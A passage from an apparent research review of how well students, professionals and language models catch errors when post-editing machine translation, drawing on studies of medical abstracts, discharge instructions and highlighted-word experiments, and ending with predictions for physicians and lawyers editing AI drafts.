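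|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1,010 | 47.5% |
| Successful | 291 | 13.7% |
| Unnecessary | 227 | 10.7% |
| Error-introducing | 196 | 9.2% |
| Value-adding | 149 | 7.0% |
| Unsuccessful | 99 | 4.7% |
| Value-adding or unnecessary (raters disagreed) | 95 | 4.5% |
| Incomplete | 58 | 2.7% |

On average, the students corrected only about a fifth of the errors, with a range of 4 to 38 percent. When they changed a marked error, they got it right about two times in three, so they failed mainly by leaving errors unchanged.

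The students' rate looks poor beside the 68 percent in Yamada's experiment, but Yamada counted only major errors. The Belgian raters marked everything they thought a master's student ought to improve, and 42 of their 99 errors were matters of register and style, such as a phrase that followed the English too closely. A student may have noticed such a phrase and found it good enough. The measured share of errors that post-editors catch therefore depends on how strict the rater was.

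In Bodart and colleagues' study, students improved the machine drafts slightly, though they also introduced 196 new errors. The 30 raw drafts together had 1,480 marked errors, and the edited versions had about 1,360 faulty passages, even with every incomplete edit counted as faulty. The researchers conclude that the edited texts were worse overall than the raw drafts, but their counts don't support this.

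Between 34 and 42 percent of the edits in the Spanish and Belgian studies were preferential. Bodart and colleagues cite similar shares, 38 and 40 percent, from experiments with students working into Finnish and Croatian. But raters often disagree about which edits are preferential. The two Belgian raters chose the same category for 76 percent of the passages both had marked. In 95 cases one saw an improvement where the other saw a pointless change, and in 74 cases one saw a new error where the other saw a harmless rewording.

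The raters also had trouble noticing errors that students had left in place. In 126 cases only one of them recorded such an error, although they had drawn up the list of errors together. Bodart and colleagues blame lapses of concentration for most of the raters' differences over which passages to mark.

### Students and professionals

Experiments that compare professionals and students directly mostly measure effort, which is often similar in the two groups. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) tracked the eyes of 25 professionals and 27 students as they post-edited from English into Spanish, and found no significant difference in editing time or fixation length. Together with Schaeffer's result for first fixations, this suggests that both groups read a draft in a similar way. These results do not show that professionals miss as many errors as students.

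Professional translators probably miss fewer errors than these students. The Spanish students' German was at about a lower-intermediate level, and many of the Japanese students did not understand "credited" in a film's credits, a word professional translators would usually know. Training seems to help with some errors more than others. In Lesznyák (2026), *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, trainees who post-edited averaged 7.9 accuracy errors in their first year and 6.4 at the end of their second, but their terminology errors rose from 3.4 to 4.3. This comparison is rough because the groups had only 15 and 16 members and the two tests may not have been equally hard.

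Classroom conditions can also make students look better than a working professional would. Yamada's students had a week, and the Belgian students had three hours for fewer than 700 words. Few clients pay for that much time, and neither study put students under deadline pressure with more documents waiting.

Students are a better guide to which kinds of error professionals miss than to how many they miss. Yamada's professional standard of 85 percent comes from an English–Italian corpus in which post-editors corrected that share of the machine's errors. Fluency errors fell in that corpus, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. The Commission's post-editors were experienced staff, and their revisers still had to correct mistranslations and wrong terms.

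## Errors that remain after post-editing, compared with human translation

Translators who work from scratch also misread sentences, skip words and choose wrong terms, so a post-edited text with errors may still be better than one translated from scratch. To find out, researchers have to count the errors in both finished texts.

A post-edited text contains the draft errors that the editor missed, plus any that the editor added:

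errors after post-editing = draft errors × (1 − share corrected) + new errors

The quality of a post-edited text depends on the draft as well as on how carefully the post-editor checks it. Suppose a draft has 20 errors and a from-scratch translation of the same text would have 10. The post-editor must correct half of the draft's errors, and add none, to match the from-scratch version. If the draft has only 8 errors, a post-editor who approves it without reading it still delivers a text with fewer errors than the from-scratch version.

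### Google's comparison of eleven workflows

Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, compared eleven ways of producing a translation at Google. They used texts from WMT's 2023 contest, 460 English paragraphs to put into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences to put into English. They started from four translations of each set:

- the original reference, a human translation that came with the contest
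- a new human translation, which they commissioned from professionals working from scratch
- the best machine draft, from the top-ranked system in the contest (GPT-4 for German, and a system called Lan-BridgeMT for Chinese)
- a middling machine draft, from an online system that finished mid-table

Linguists then corrected the new human translation and both machine drafts, and a different group corrected the human translation a second time. Liu and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, revise the same three texts using automatic error reports. Expert raters marked the errors in all eleven versions with MQM, which gives each error a type and a severity. The scores are error points per segment, so lower is better. Scores can't be compared between the two columns because the German segments were paragraphs and the English ones were sentences.

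| Workflow | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 2.80 | 5.63 |
| New human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| New human translation, revised once by a linguist | 3.53 | 1.91 |
| New human translation, revised twice by linguists | 3.70 | 1.82 |
| New human translation, revised by a language model | 2.76 | 1.82 |
| Best machine draft | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| Best machine draft, post-edited | 2.98 | 1.87 |
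| Best machine draft, revised by a language model | 3.36 | 1.94 |
| Middling machine draft | 6.45 | 3.98 |
| Middling machine draft, post-edited | 3.83 | 2.23 |
| Middling machine draft, revised by a language model | 4.02 | 2.45 |

Post-editing the best draft produced a significantly better translation than the new human translation in both language pairs. Post-editing the middling draft produced one about as good as the new translation in German (3.83 against 3.79) and slightly worse in English (2.23 against 2.05).

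The comparison depends on who did the human translation. The original German reference scored 2.80, slightly better than the post-edited best draft, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The original English reference scored 5.63, worse than even the unedited middling draft. The gap between these human references and the new translations is larger than most of the gains from editing. A claim of "better than human translation" therefore means little unless the study also reports how good the human translation was. Liu and colleagues say their budget did not let them study this variation between translators.

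A second round of human revision left the German text slightly worse than one round had (3.70 against 3.53, where lower is better) and the English text slightly better. The researchers assumed that two rounds bring the cost to 2.2 times that of a new translation, while post-editing a machine draft costs about 0.6 times as much as a new translation. They based these ratios on earlier studies and Google's internal figures because their actual costs are confidential.

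### Many changes, few serious corrections

Liu and colleagues counted how many German paragraphs the linguists changed, and how the number of major errors differed afterwards.

| Text the linguists corrected | Paragraphs changed | Change in major errors |
|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 35% | −2.7% |
| Best machine draft | 68% | −4.3% |
| Middling machine draft | 87% | −41.3% |

The post-editors changed 314 of the 460 paragraphs in the best draft, but major errors fell only from 211 to about 202. In the middling draft, they changed 400 paragraphs, and major errors fell from 470 to about 276. A client who saw only the number of changed paragraphs would not know that major errors fell by about 4% in the best draft and 41% in the middling one.

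The change in major errors is a net figure. Liu and colleagues could not trace individual errors automatically, so the linguists may have corrected many more than nine and introduced new ones. The paragraphs were also long, and editing a single comma could make a whole paragraph count as changed.

Most of the improvement in the best draft seems to have come from small repairs. The error score fell by 0.32 points per paragraph, or about 147 points over the whole text. At the usual 5 points each, nine major errors would account for less than a third of that. The share of paragraphs without any error rose from 33.5 percent in the draft to 45.7 percent in the finished text, while the share with serious problems (5 or more error points) fell only from 26.5 to 23.3 percent.

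Editing also made some paragraphs worse. Liu and colleagues sorted the paragraphs into three groups (no errors, fewer than 5 points, and 5 or more), and some moved into a worse group after editing by either a linguist or the language model. The linguists worsened paragraphs less often than the model when editing the best machine draft, but more often when editing the human translation.

The linguists changed 35 percent of the paragraphs in the human translation and 68 percent of those in the best machine draft, although the human translation had more major errors and a worse score. In the Chinese data the shares were 47.5 and 71 percent. Liu and colleagues suggested that editors overlook the kinds of errors they might make themselves. Gemini 1.0 Ultra showed the opposite weakness. It cut major errors in the human translation by 27.8 percent but left the best machine draft with 8.5 percent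 more of them than before. Current models are far better, so they may not have the same trouble with machine drafts.

The linguists' behaviour has other possible explanations. People who expect a machine draft may edit it more heavily, and one translator's wording may suit another's taste. Neither would explain why the heavier editing removed so few major errors. Yamada's students also overlooked the errors that resembled their own, but they were editing a machine draft. This suggests that neural output now contains some of the errors that people find hardest to see.

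### Accuracy errors in the drafts

Accuracy errors made up more than half of the major errors in all the translations that Liu and colleagues started from. They broke errors down by type only for these texts, so the number of accuracy errors left after editing is unknown.

| Starting text | German: major errors | German: of these, accuracy | English: major errors | English: of these, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
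| Original reference | 186 | 114 (61%) | 955 | 851 (89%) |
| New human translation | 263 | 149 (57%) | 284 | 229 (81%) |
| Best machine draft | 211 | 108 (51%) | 260 | 221 (85%) |
| Middling machine draft | 470 | 275 (59%) | 648 | 568 (88%) |

The best unedited machine draft had fewer major accuracy errors than either German human translation, so a post-editor could have matched the professionals on this measure without correcting any of them. A post-editor of the middling draft would have had to correct 46 percent of its major accuracy errors, without adding any, to match the new German translation, and 60 percent to match the new English one.

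Hospital discharge instructions show how much this threshold can vary with the language. For *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), professional translators rated 148 sections in each of four languages without knowing whether a person or an AI system had translated them. Nobody post-edited the AI versions. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the share of faulty AI sections that a post-editor would have to correct to match the professional translation.

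| Language | AI sections with clinically important errors | Professional sections with such errors | Share to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 0% |
| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 67% |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 86% |

In Spanish, even a careless post-editor would have done at least as well as the professional translator. In Somali, an editor who corrected 85 percent of the errors, which Yamada took as the professional standard, would still have fallen just short of the translator. That standard covers all types of error in a different language pair, so it is only a rough guide here.

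The professional translations were not safe either. In Chinese, 20 of the 34 complete sets of professionally translated instructions had at least one clinically important error. A hospital will judge post-editing too harshly if it compares it with flawless translation.

### Omissions in a blind test

Translators may judge a text by where they think it came from. The insurance study by Fischer and Läubli avoids this problem because its translators believed the professional segments were also machine output. They edited the segments and flagged those with missing content or a wrong specialist term.

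| Translation from German | Wrong terms, professional | Wrong terms, machine | Omissions, professional | Omissions, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 8 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 1 | 5 |
| Into French | 27 of 237 | 39 of 238 | 14 | 12 |
| Into Italian | 18 of 244 | 19 of 248 | 4 | 1 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across the three languages, the translators found omissions in 19 of 631 professional segments and 18 of 636 machine segments, about 3 percent of each. Wrong terms were more common in the machine segments, at 11.5 percent compared with 8.4 percent, even though the researchers had also trained the system on the company's terminology.

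The translators also edited professional and machine segments at more similar rates than Google's linguists did. Into English, they edited 13 percent of the professional segments and 25 percent of the machine segments. Into Italian, they edited 27 percent of the professional segments and 20 percent of the machine segments. One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had written. The smaller gap is consistent with translators editing machine drafts more heavily partly because they know a machine wrote them. But these translators also had instructions to leave style alone, which Google's linguists may not have had, so the two studies don't settle the question.

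Fischer and Läubli's counts also have limits. The form had no box for an ordinary mistranslation, and the study compared two kinds of draft, not a finished post-edited text with a finished human one. The translators had 90 minutes for 150 segments, and three ran out of time. They worked in spreadsheets that, unlike their usual software, did not highlight the company's official terms, so they probably missed some wrong ones.

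### Distorted findings in medical abstracts

Cochrane reviews the evidence on medical treatments and publishes abstracts that doctors use to make decisions. Its French branch has translated these abstracts since 2010 and began using statistical machine translation with post-editing in 2013. Hanna Martikainen studied the resulting translations over several years, focusing on errors that could change how a reader understands a treatment's effects.

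*A functional approach to translation quality assessment* (Martikainen, 2018) started from 100 abstracts in which reviewers had already marked the serious errors. Professionals had translated half of the abstracts, and the other half were post-edited, mainly by professional translators and partly by medical volunteers.

| Type of serious error | 50 human translations | 50 post-edited texts |
|---|---|---|
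| Terminology and word choice | 48 | 18 |
| Omission | 6 | 19 |
| Addition | 7 | 1 |
| Grammar | 7 | 14 |
| Syntax | 9 | 6 |
| Distorted meaning | no such category | 14 |
| Total | 77 | 73 |

Both methods left about 1.5 serious errors per abstract. Martikainen warns against using the figures to compare the two methods, because medical experts reviewed the human translations while a linguist reviewed the post-edited ones. The medical experts were probably stricter about terminology, which would explain much of the 48. The omissions are harder to explain this way, and she suspects that post-editors changed too little of the draft.

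Some of the worst errors were in the human translations. In one abstract, a yoga group "showed significant improvement" in a score for satisfaction with life, but the translator wrote in French that there was no significant improvement. All the errors in the sample that added or dropped a negation were in human translations. Martikainen still expected such errors to be more frequent in post-edited texts than the sample suggested, because statistical systems often lost or added negations.

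Martikainen then annotated a larger collection, using the same scheme for both methods to make the comparison fairer. In *Qualité fonctionnelle et distorsion d'interprétation en traduction médicale* (2017), she reports that post-edited texts had more distortions from translation errors, many of them inherited from the machine. Human translations had more distortions from biased phrasing, in which the French sounds more or less certain than the English. She attributes this to the extra interpretation required to translate from scratch.

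The translation of "may" shows how such a bias arises. In Cochrane reviews, the word signals a particular strength of evidence, as in the statement that a treatment "may reduce mortality" in adults with sepsis. A French translation can use *pourrait*, which keeps the doubt, or *peut*, which can also mean "can". A doctor who reads *peut réduire la mortalité* may conclude that the treatment is known to work. A reader who checks only the French has no reason to object, because *peut* is a correct translation of "may" in many other sentences.

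Newer systems changed the result. In Martikainen's *Post-Editing Neural MT in Medical LSP* (2019), master's students post-edited Cochrane abstracts translated by the neural system DeepL. The counts cover sentences about a treatment's possible benefit and sentences reporting no effect or no difference.

| Pattern in the English | Occurrences | Biased in the draft | Biased after post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
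| "may", with a possible benefit | 155 | 142 | 135 |
| "no" or "any", with an effect or difference | 386 | 218 | 212 |

The students left 135 of the 142 overstated uses of "may" in place. In the second pattern, DeepL often used *aucun*, an emphatic "no … at all", where Cochrane's experts want a plain negative. This makes it sound as if researchers had shown that the treatment does nothing, when they may only have failed to find an effect.

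Some of these may not be errors. One reviewer of the article, whose comments the journal published, thought that several of the supposedly biased examples were perfectly good French. Martikainen replied that the judgements were partly subjective and that she had based them on the majority opinion of specialists in the field. The reviewer also objected that most of the students were new to both post-editing and medical translation, and that eight were not native speakers of French. Martikainen accepted that the results might not apply to professionals, but expected that experienced translators would also leave most of these phrases unchanged unless they had learned how medical results should be presented.

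There was no from-scratch translation of these abstracts to compare with the post-edited ones. In *Expression de l'incertitude en traduction automatique neuronale*, Martikainen argues that older statistical drafts could be more neutral than a human translator because they followed the English closely, while neural systems imitate human translators so well that they also overstate the evidence. If so, post-editing no longer protects against this distortion, and the finding from the earlier collection applies only to statistical drafts. Cochrane now requires a translator who knows both the language and the subject well enough to revise all AI-assisted translations.

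### What editors add and leave out

Subject knowledge reduces the total number of errors, but it does not prevent all kinds equally. In the French abstracts that Minder and colleagues examined, the texts edited by specialists had 131 errors and those edited by translators had 190. The table shows where those errors came from.

| Origin of the error in the finished text | Specialists | Translators |
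|---|---|---|
| Draft error left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Draft error replaced with another error | 30 | 33 |
| Correct wording replaced with an error | 33 | 26 |
| Total | 131 | 190 |

Nearly half of the errors in the specialists' texts were in wording they had written themselves, compared with under a third for the translators. The specialists' texts also had a larger share of content errors. Omissions and overly literal phrases were among the specialists' five most frequent error types, while the translators had more trouble with complicated noun phrases and terminology. Specialists who had written the papers may not have noticed when a sentence lost a detail.

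All of the critical errors that remained after editing were in one text by one translator. An average over the four translators would have hidden how uneven the risk was. Like Martikainen's 2019 work, the study had no from-scratch translations, so it shows how editors differ but not whether either group did better than a translator working without machine output.

### Readers who also miss errors

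Every count in this section depends on people who read a translation and mark its errors. Their task is much like a post-editor's, and they miss errors too. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured how many errors they miss by giving raters a second look at texts that someone had already marked. The raters were 18 professional translators who regularly do this work, and the texts were news stories from the same 2023 contest that Google's eleven-way comparison drew on.

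Some raters reviewed their own marks and others reviewed a colleague's, without being told where the marks came from. They could delete, change or add marks. The figures are percentages of the original marks.

| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
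| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Added | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

On a second reading of a German translation, raters deleted an average of 10 of every 100 errors they had marked and added 41. Their first reading had found about 70 percent of the errors they recognised after two readings. For Chinese into English, the share was about 75 percent. A second reading by a colleague raised the total by about a third in both language pairs, but we don't know how many errors a third reader would have found.

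Raters miss some errors, so an ordinary MQM count is closer to a minimum than to a total. This matters less for comparing two workflows than for judging either one alone, because raters miss errors in both. It could still bias a comparison if errors were harder to see in one kind of text. Post-editors tend to remove obvious errors and leave those that read fluently, so raters may undercount the errors left in post-edited texts. But translators who misread a source sentence also produce errors that read fluently, so the size of this effect is unknown.

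The raters often disagreed about which translation was better. When two raters working separately ranked two translations of the same segment, with ties allowed, they agreed only 53 percent of the time for Chinese into English and 57 percent for English into German. When both worked from existing marks, agreement rose to about 57 and 65 percent. Averaging over hundreds of segments smooths out much of this disagreement, but a second reader might easily reverse the verdict on a single letter or report.

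Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would accept plainly wrong marks. In one document per language pair, they labelled random stretches of one or two words as major errors, choosing only words that none of three earlier raters had marked. They expected the second raters to keep almost none of these false marks. On average, the raters left 13 percent untouched in the Chinese–English document and 25 percent in the English–German one. The typical rater left fewer untouched, 9 and 13.5 percent respectively, but one rater kept almost 79 percent.

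## Planted errors and highlighted words

Raters overlook errors and disagree about what counts as one, so any count of what a post-editor missed is open to argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known errors in a draft and checking whether each one is still there after post-editing. Planted errors also give a clear test of whether it helps post-editors to highlight the words most likely to be wrong, which is a common proposal.

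Word-level quality estimation software does this by predicting which words of a draft need correcting, without a finished translation to compare them with. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such marks help professionals, using English texts translated into Italian and Dutch by NLLB, an open-source neural system from Meta.

### Four ways of editing the same draft

Each editor in the main task worked under one of four conditions:

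- **No marks.** Editors saw the plain draft beside the source text.
- **Marks from a trained detector.** The detector, XCOMET-XXL, had learned from translations in which people had marked the errors.
- **Marks from the translation model's own uncertainty.** The researchers had NLLB score its draft ten times, each time with random parts of its network switched off. Words whose probability varied most from run to run received a mark.
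- **Marks from other editors' agreement.** Three professionals per language had corrected the drafts beforehand. Words that two of them had changed received the mark for a minor error, and words that all three had changed received the mark for a major one. The researchers treat this as the best that software could hope to achieve.

The study employed 42 professionals, 21 per language. In each language, three supplied the agreement marks, 12 edited in the main task and six judged quality. The main task therefore had 24 editors, three per condition in each language. A warm-up task measured everyone's speed, so that each group of three had one fast, one average and one slow translator.

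The main task had 325 segments, about half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts. Everyone then edited another 50 segments without marks, which gave a baseline for each person. The researchers picked documents in which the trained detector found at least three errors, so the drafts were probably worse than NLLB's usual output.

Before producing any highlights, the researchers planted the same 13 critical errors in the main texts in both languages. One error changed "No significant differences were found" to mean that there were significant differences. Others swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms, or replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with a different one.

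### Speed and quality

No kind of mark made editors consistently faster. Editing time depended much more on the editor and the segment. Compared with their own unmarked baseline, two thirds of the editors who had marks were slower on the biomedical texts, and two thirds were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors stop to check the terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly reword a marked phrase in a post. But the biomedical baseline was only 16 segments. The paper also reports that marks sped up the Italian editors, but the coefficients in its model of editing time are positive, which means those editors took longer.

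Editors changed only between 20 and 37 percent of the characters in the highlighted text. To assess quality, the six judges marked errors in 148 randomly chosen segments, in the raw draft and in every edited version. The table gives the average number of major errors per editor and the share of all characters that the editors changed in the main task.

| Version | Italian: text changed | Italian: major errors | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: major errors |
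|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw draft | – | 55 | – | 39 |
| No marks | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Trained detector | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |
| Editors' agreement | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |

In Italian, the agreement marks were associated with the best result and the uncertainty marks with the worst edited version, while in Dutch this was reversed. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may explain why the results differed between the two languages. With three editors for each type of mark in each language, one unusually careful or careless person could also produce much of this pattern.

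The Italian editors without marks changed the least text of any group, yet they left fewer major errors than two groups that changed roughly three times as much. The Italian group with uncertainty marks finished with 30 major accuracy errors, against 26 in the raw draft, so either these editors added errors or the judges were inconsistent. Overall quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not reflect these differences. They rose substantially after editing in all four conditions and were similar across them.

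### How many planted errors the editors caught

Six editors, three per language, worked under each condition, so the 13 planted errors gave each condition 78 chances for a correction. The table shows how many of the six editors corrected each of some of these errors, and the total corrections for all 13.

| Planted error | No marks | Trained detector | Model's uncertainty | Editors' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
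| Negation removed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Text added | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Numbers swapped | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong medical term | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong acronym (one of four) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All 13 errors, of 78 chances | 34 (44%) | 47 (60%) | 47 (60%) | 49 (63%) |

When no words were highlighted, professionals who regularly post-edit left more than half of the critical errors in the text. Some errors were very hard to spot, such as the four wrong acronyms, which this group corrected only once in 24 chances. Without the acronyms, the group's correction rate rises to 61 percent, still far below the 85 percent that Yamada used as a professional standard.

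The marks raised the rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. About half to two thirds of the gain came from the acronyms, which readers can easily overlook as technical details. The marks did not help editors correct the missing negation, which reversed a medical finding. Both the detector and the uncertainty method had marked that passage in both languages, but at most half of the editors put the "no" back. A deletion leaves no wrong word to highlight, so the mark has to fall on the surrounding words, which are correct.

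A study this small can detect only large effects. If all 78 chances to catch an error were independent, a comparison between two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points, or about 32 within one language. The observed gains are smaller. For the two automatic methods, the plausible range is about 1 to 32 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because six people supplied all 78 chances and a careful editor tends to catch several errors. It is reasonable to believe that marks helped somewhat, but the study can't rank the three kinds of mark or rule out moderate differences in speed or overall quality.

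### Why the best marks did little

A mark adds nothing when it falls on a word that the editor would have changed anyway. To check how often this happened, Sarti and colleagues looked at how editors who saw no marks had treated the same words. These editors had changed the text under the agreement marks 2.5 times as often as the rest of the text in Dutch and six times as often in Italian. Randomly placed marks would have given a ratio of about 1.2.

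The agreement marks were also an imperfect guide to errors, because they recorded other professionals' changes, some of which were matters of taste, and those professionals also missed errors. About two thirds of the planted errors carried an agreement mark. For the rest, it seems no more than one of the three earlier editors had edited the incorrect words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a single editor's changes matched the three editors' agreement at only 0.53 to 0.55, even though that editor was one of the three.

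Even when a mark is accurate, the editor still has to do the hardest part of the work, which is to go back to the source text and find out what is wrong. The uncertainty method marked every planted error in both languages, but editors who used it still failed to correct 31 of 78. They did no better than editors who used the detector, which marked only about 62 percent of the errors.

False alarms presumably made this worse. Most editors said afterwards that the marks had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors. One called the marks "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes", and some ignored them to check each sentence themselves. Only one editor with the agreement marks found them helpful. But the marks evidently did influence the editors, at least in Italian, where those with marks changed more than twice as much text as those without.

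### Other tests of marked words

Four years earlier, in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) had asked how accurate marks must be to help. Sixteen professional translators and one student corrected a neural system's German translations of 32 segments of Wikipedia text. The marks came from a real detector or from simulated ones with higher F1 scores, which fall both when a detector misses wrong words and when it marks right ones. The researchers simulated the better detectors by deliberately introducing errors into the correct labels.

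| Accuracy of marks (F1) | Rated helpfulness, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| 63.5% (real detector) | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3.25 |
| 85% | 7 |
| 95% | 8 |

Editors were also faster with the more accurate marks, and Shenoy and colleagues concluded that marks start to help at an F1 of about 80 percent. The trial had no condition without marks, so it cannot show that even the best marks are better than none. Translations also came closer to a reference as the marks improved, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because the simulated marks were derived from the same reference data and so steered editors towards it.

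The 80 percent threshold may be out of reach for real marks. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marking errors in the same translations agreed with each other at an F1 of at most 0.51. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, but a detector can hardly satisfy every editor when trained people disagree this much about where the errors are.

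Studies of whole tools report more encouraging results, though they do not isolate the effect of the marks. In the user study for *IntelliCAT* (2021), nine participants finished 19 percent faster than with plain post-editing, but the tool also suggested replacement wordings and showed which source words matched which translated ones. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025), 12 volunteers worked on eight sentences each and reported less mental effort when GPT-4o marked and explained suspected errors than when the same tool gave no suggestions. The study did not count how many errors they caught. An explanation beside the mark might solve part of the problem in QE4PE, where editors knew only that a word was suspect, but neither study measured this.

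### Errors outside the marks

Highlights could do harm if editors checked unhighlighted text less carefully. QE4PE offers a way to look for this by comparing how much editors changed the same stretches of text with and without highlights. The figures are percentages of characters changed.

| Language and kind of mark | Marked text: editors with marks | Marked text: editors without | Unmarked text: editors with marks | Unmarked text: editors without |
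|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, trained detector | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Italian, agreement | 37 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20 | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| Dutch, agreement | 26 | 28 | 6 | 11 |

The Dutch figures are consistent with marks drawing attention away from unmarked words. In Dutch, editors with marks changed the marked words about as often as editors without marks changed the same words, but they changed the other words only a little over half as often. In Italian, editors with marks edited more heavily throughout, including the unmarked words. The Dutch gap may also have arisen because the three editors without marks happened to edit heavily. Less editing is not necessarily worse, since the Dutch group with uncertainty marks left the fewest major errors.

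The planted errors give a more direct check, but the numbers are very small. The trained detector missed three of the 13 in both languages. Editors who saw its marks corrected those three a little over a third of the time, about the same rate as editors without marks. They corrected the other ten 68 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for editors without marks. One worrying exception to these averages is the added text in the table of planted errors. All six editors without marks removed it, but three of the six with marks left it in.

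In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) ran a larger test on people who were scoring translations rather than correcting them. GPT-4 marked suspected errors in German translations for professional translators to accept, change or delete. The researchers also planted errors and left them unmarked. Evaluators with GPT-4's marks flagged 71 percent of the planted errors, and evaluators without marks flagged 56 percent. Right after a planted error, the first group accepted 73 percent of GPT-4's marks, down from 84 percent just before it, so they noticed GPT-4's failures and became warier.

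This is good evidence that marks need not keep people from noticing other errors, but the planted errors were easy. In the paper's example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends in nonsense about squirrels, which any reader would catch without the source text. The evidence is weaker for subtler errors. Where GPT-4 marked nothing, the evaluators mostly added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that GPT-4 had missed little, but the result would look the same if the evaluators had stopped checking those segments.

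## What the translation studies predict for clinicians and lawyers, and where the comparison fails

The translation experiments did not include physicians or lawyers working on their own documents, but the results are specific enough to suggest six predictions about what happens when these professionals edit drafts from language models. Each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

### Typing will fall more than time

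Physicians and lawyers who receive drafts will probably type much less but save proportionally less time, because they still have to read and check the draft. The Greek professionals who post-edited neural drafts in 2018 made 62 percent fewer keystrokes per text but finished only about 20 percent sooner.

Suppose a physician spends ten minutes on a note, six of them typing. A draft cuts the typing to two minutes but takes two minutes to check, so the note now takes eight minutes. Typing has fallen by 67 percent and total time by 20 percent.

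The prediction fails if total time, including reading and looking things up, falls by about the same share as typing time and the signed texts contain no more errors than before. Researchers have to count the errors too, because a physician who signs drafts without reading them also saves nearly all the time.

### Signed texts will stay close to the draft and become more alike

Two physicians who edit the same draft should sign notes that are more alike than if each had written one from scratch. In the Belgian classroom experiment, students' edited translations had the same level of lexical variety as the drafts they received. The people who edited machine-drafted wedding vows and apologies produced texts closer to the model's style than to their own.

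Testing this prediction requires a comparison group, because any two notes about the same visit share many words. The 2013 trial in three languages had one, since it also measured how close unaided translations came to the machine's suggestions. The prediction fails if signed notes are no closer to the draft than notes by colleagues who never saw it.

### Edit rates will fall as drafts improve, and will be a poor guide to care

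HTER and similar scores should fall as language models improve, no matter how carefully people review the drafts. Minder and colleagues' 2026 study of French research abstracts shows this pattern for three commercial systems. DeepL's drafts were the best by the researchers' error marks, followed by Systran's and then eTranslation's.

| System that wrote the draft | HTER, subject specialists | HTER, translators |
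|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| Systran | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| eTranslation | 24.4 | 10.6 |

Automatic quality scores also understated the value of review. Editing raised scores from COMET, a neural network that rates translations, by less than one point for either group. The improvement was far larger when measured by the errors the researchers marked.

The prediction fails if edit rates stay level while drafts improve, or if, among people who edit the same drafts, the edit rate reliably predicts the share of errors they catch. The French study gives some support to the second possibility, because the specialists edited more than the translators and also caught more errors. The QE4PE experiment is evidence against it, since its Italian editors without marks changed the least text but did not leave the most errors.

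### The errors left will be fluent, and reviewers will catch a smaller share

As drafts improve, more of the remaining errors are likely to be fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, and reviewers are likely to correct a smaller share of them. The signed text can still contain fewer errors. If a reviewer corrects 15 of 20 errors in a weak draft and 4 of 8 in a better one, the share corrected falls from 75 to 50 percent, but the number of errors left also falls, from 5 to 4.

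The evidence that editors correct a smaller share of errors as drafts improve is weaker than the evidence about the kind of error involved. Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the major errors in the neural draft than in the statistical one, but the difference could be due to chance. In the study by Minder and colleagues, texts edited from DeepL's drafts scored 84.5, while those edited from Systran's weaker drafts scored 89.7. This is consistent with good drafts making editors less alert, but the comparison covers only 24 abstracts.

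To test the prediction in medicine or law, researchers need a list of the errors in each draft, or they have to plant some. The prediction fails if reviewers catch the same share of errors in good drafts as in poor ones, or if someone who reads only the signed text could see most of the errors that remain after review.

### Reviewers will make needless changes while missing errors

If the translation findings carry over, physicians and lawyers will reword acceptable sentences and leave wrong ones uncorrected in the same document. The Belgian master's students left most of the marked errors in place, yet made more than 200 changes that the raters considered pointless. Professionals also made purely stylistic changes to nearly half of the literary sentences in the Sinhala study.

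The prediction is wrong if experts compare the draft, the signed text and the source material and judge that nearly all the changes fixed a real fault, or if reviewers leave hardly any errors. The experts should come from the same profession as the reviewers, because a layperson might see changing "chest discomfort" to "chest pain" as a matter of taste when it could affect how urgently the next physician acts.

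### A second reader will inherit errors from the edited text

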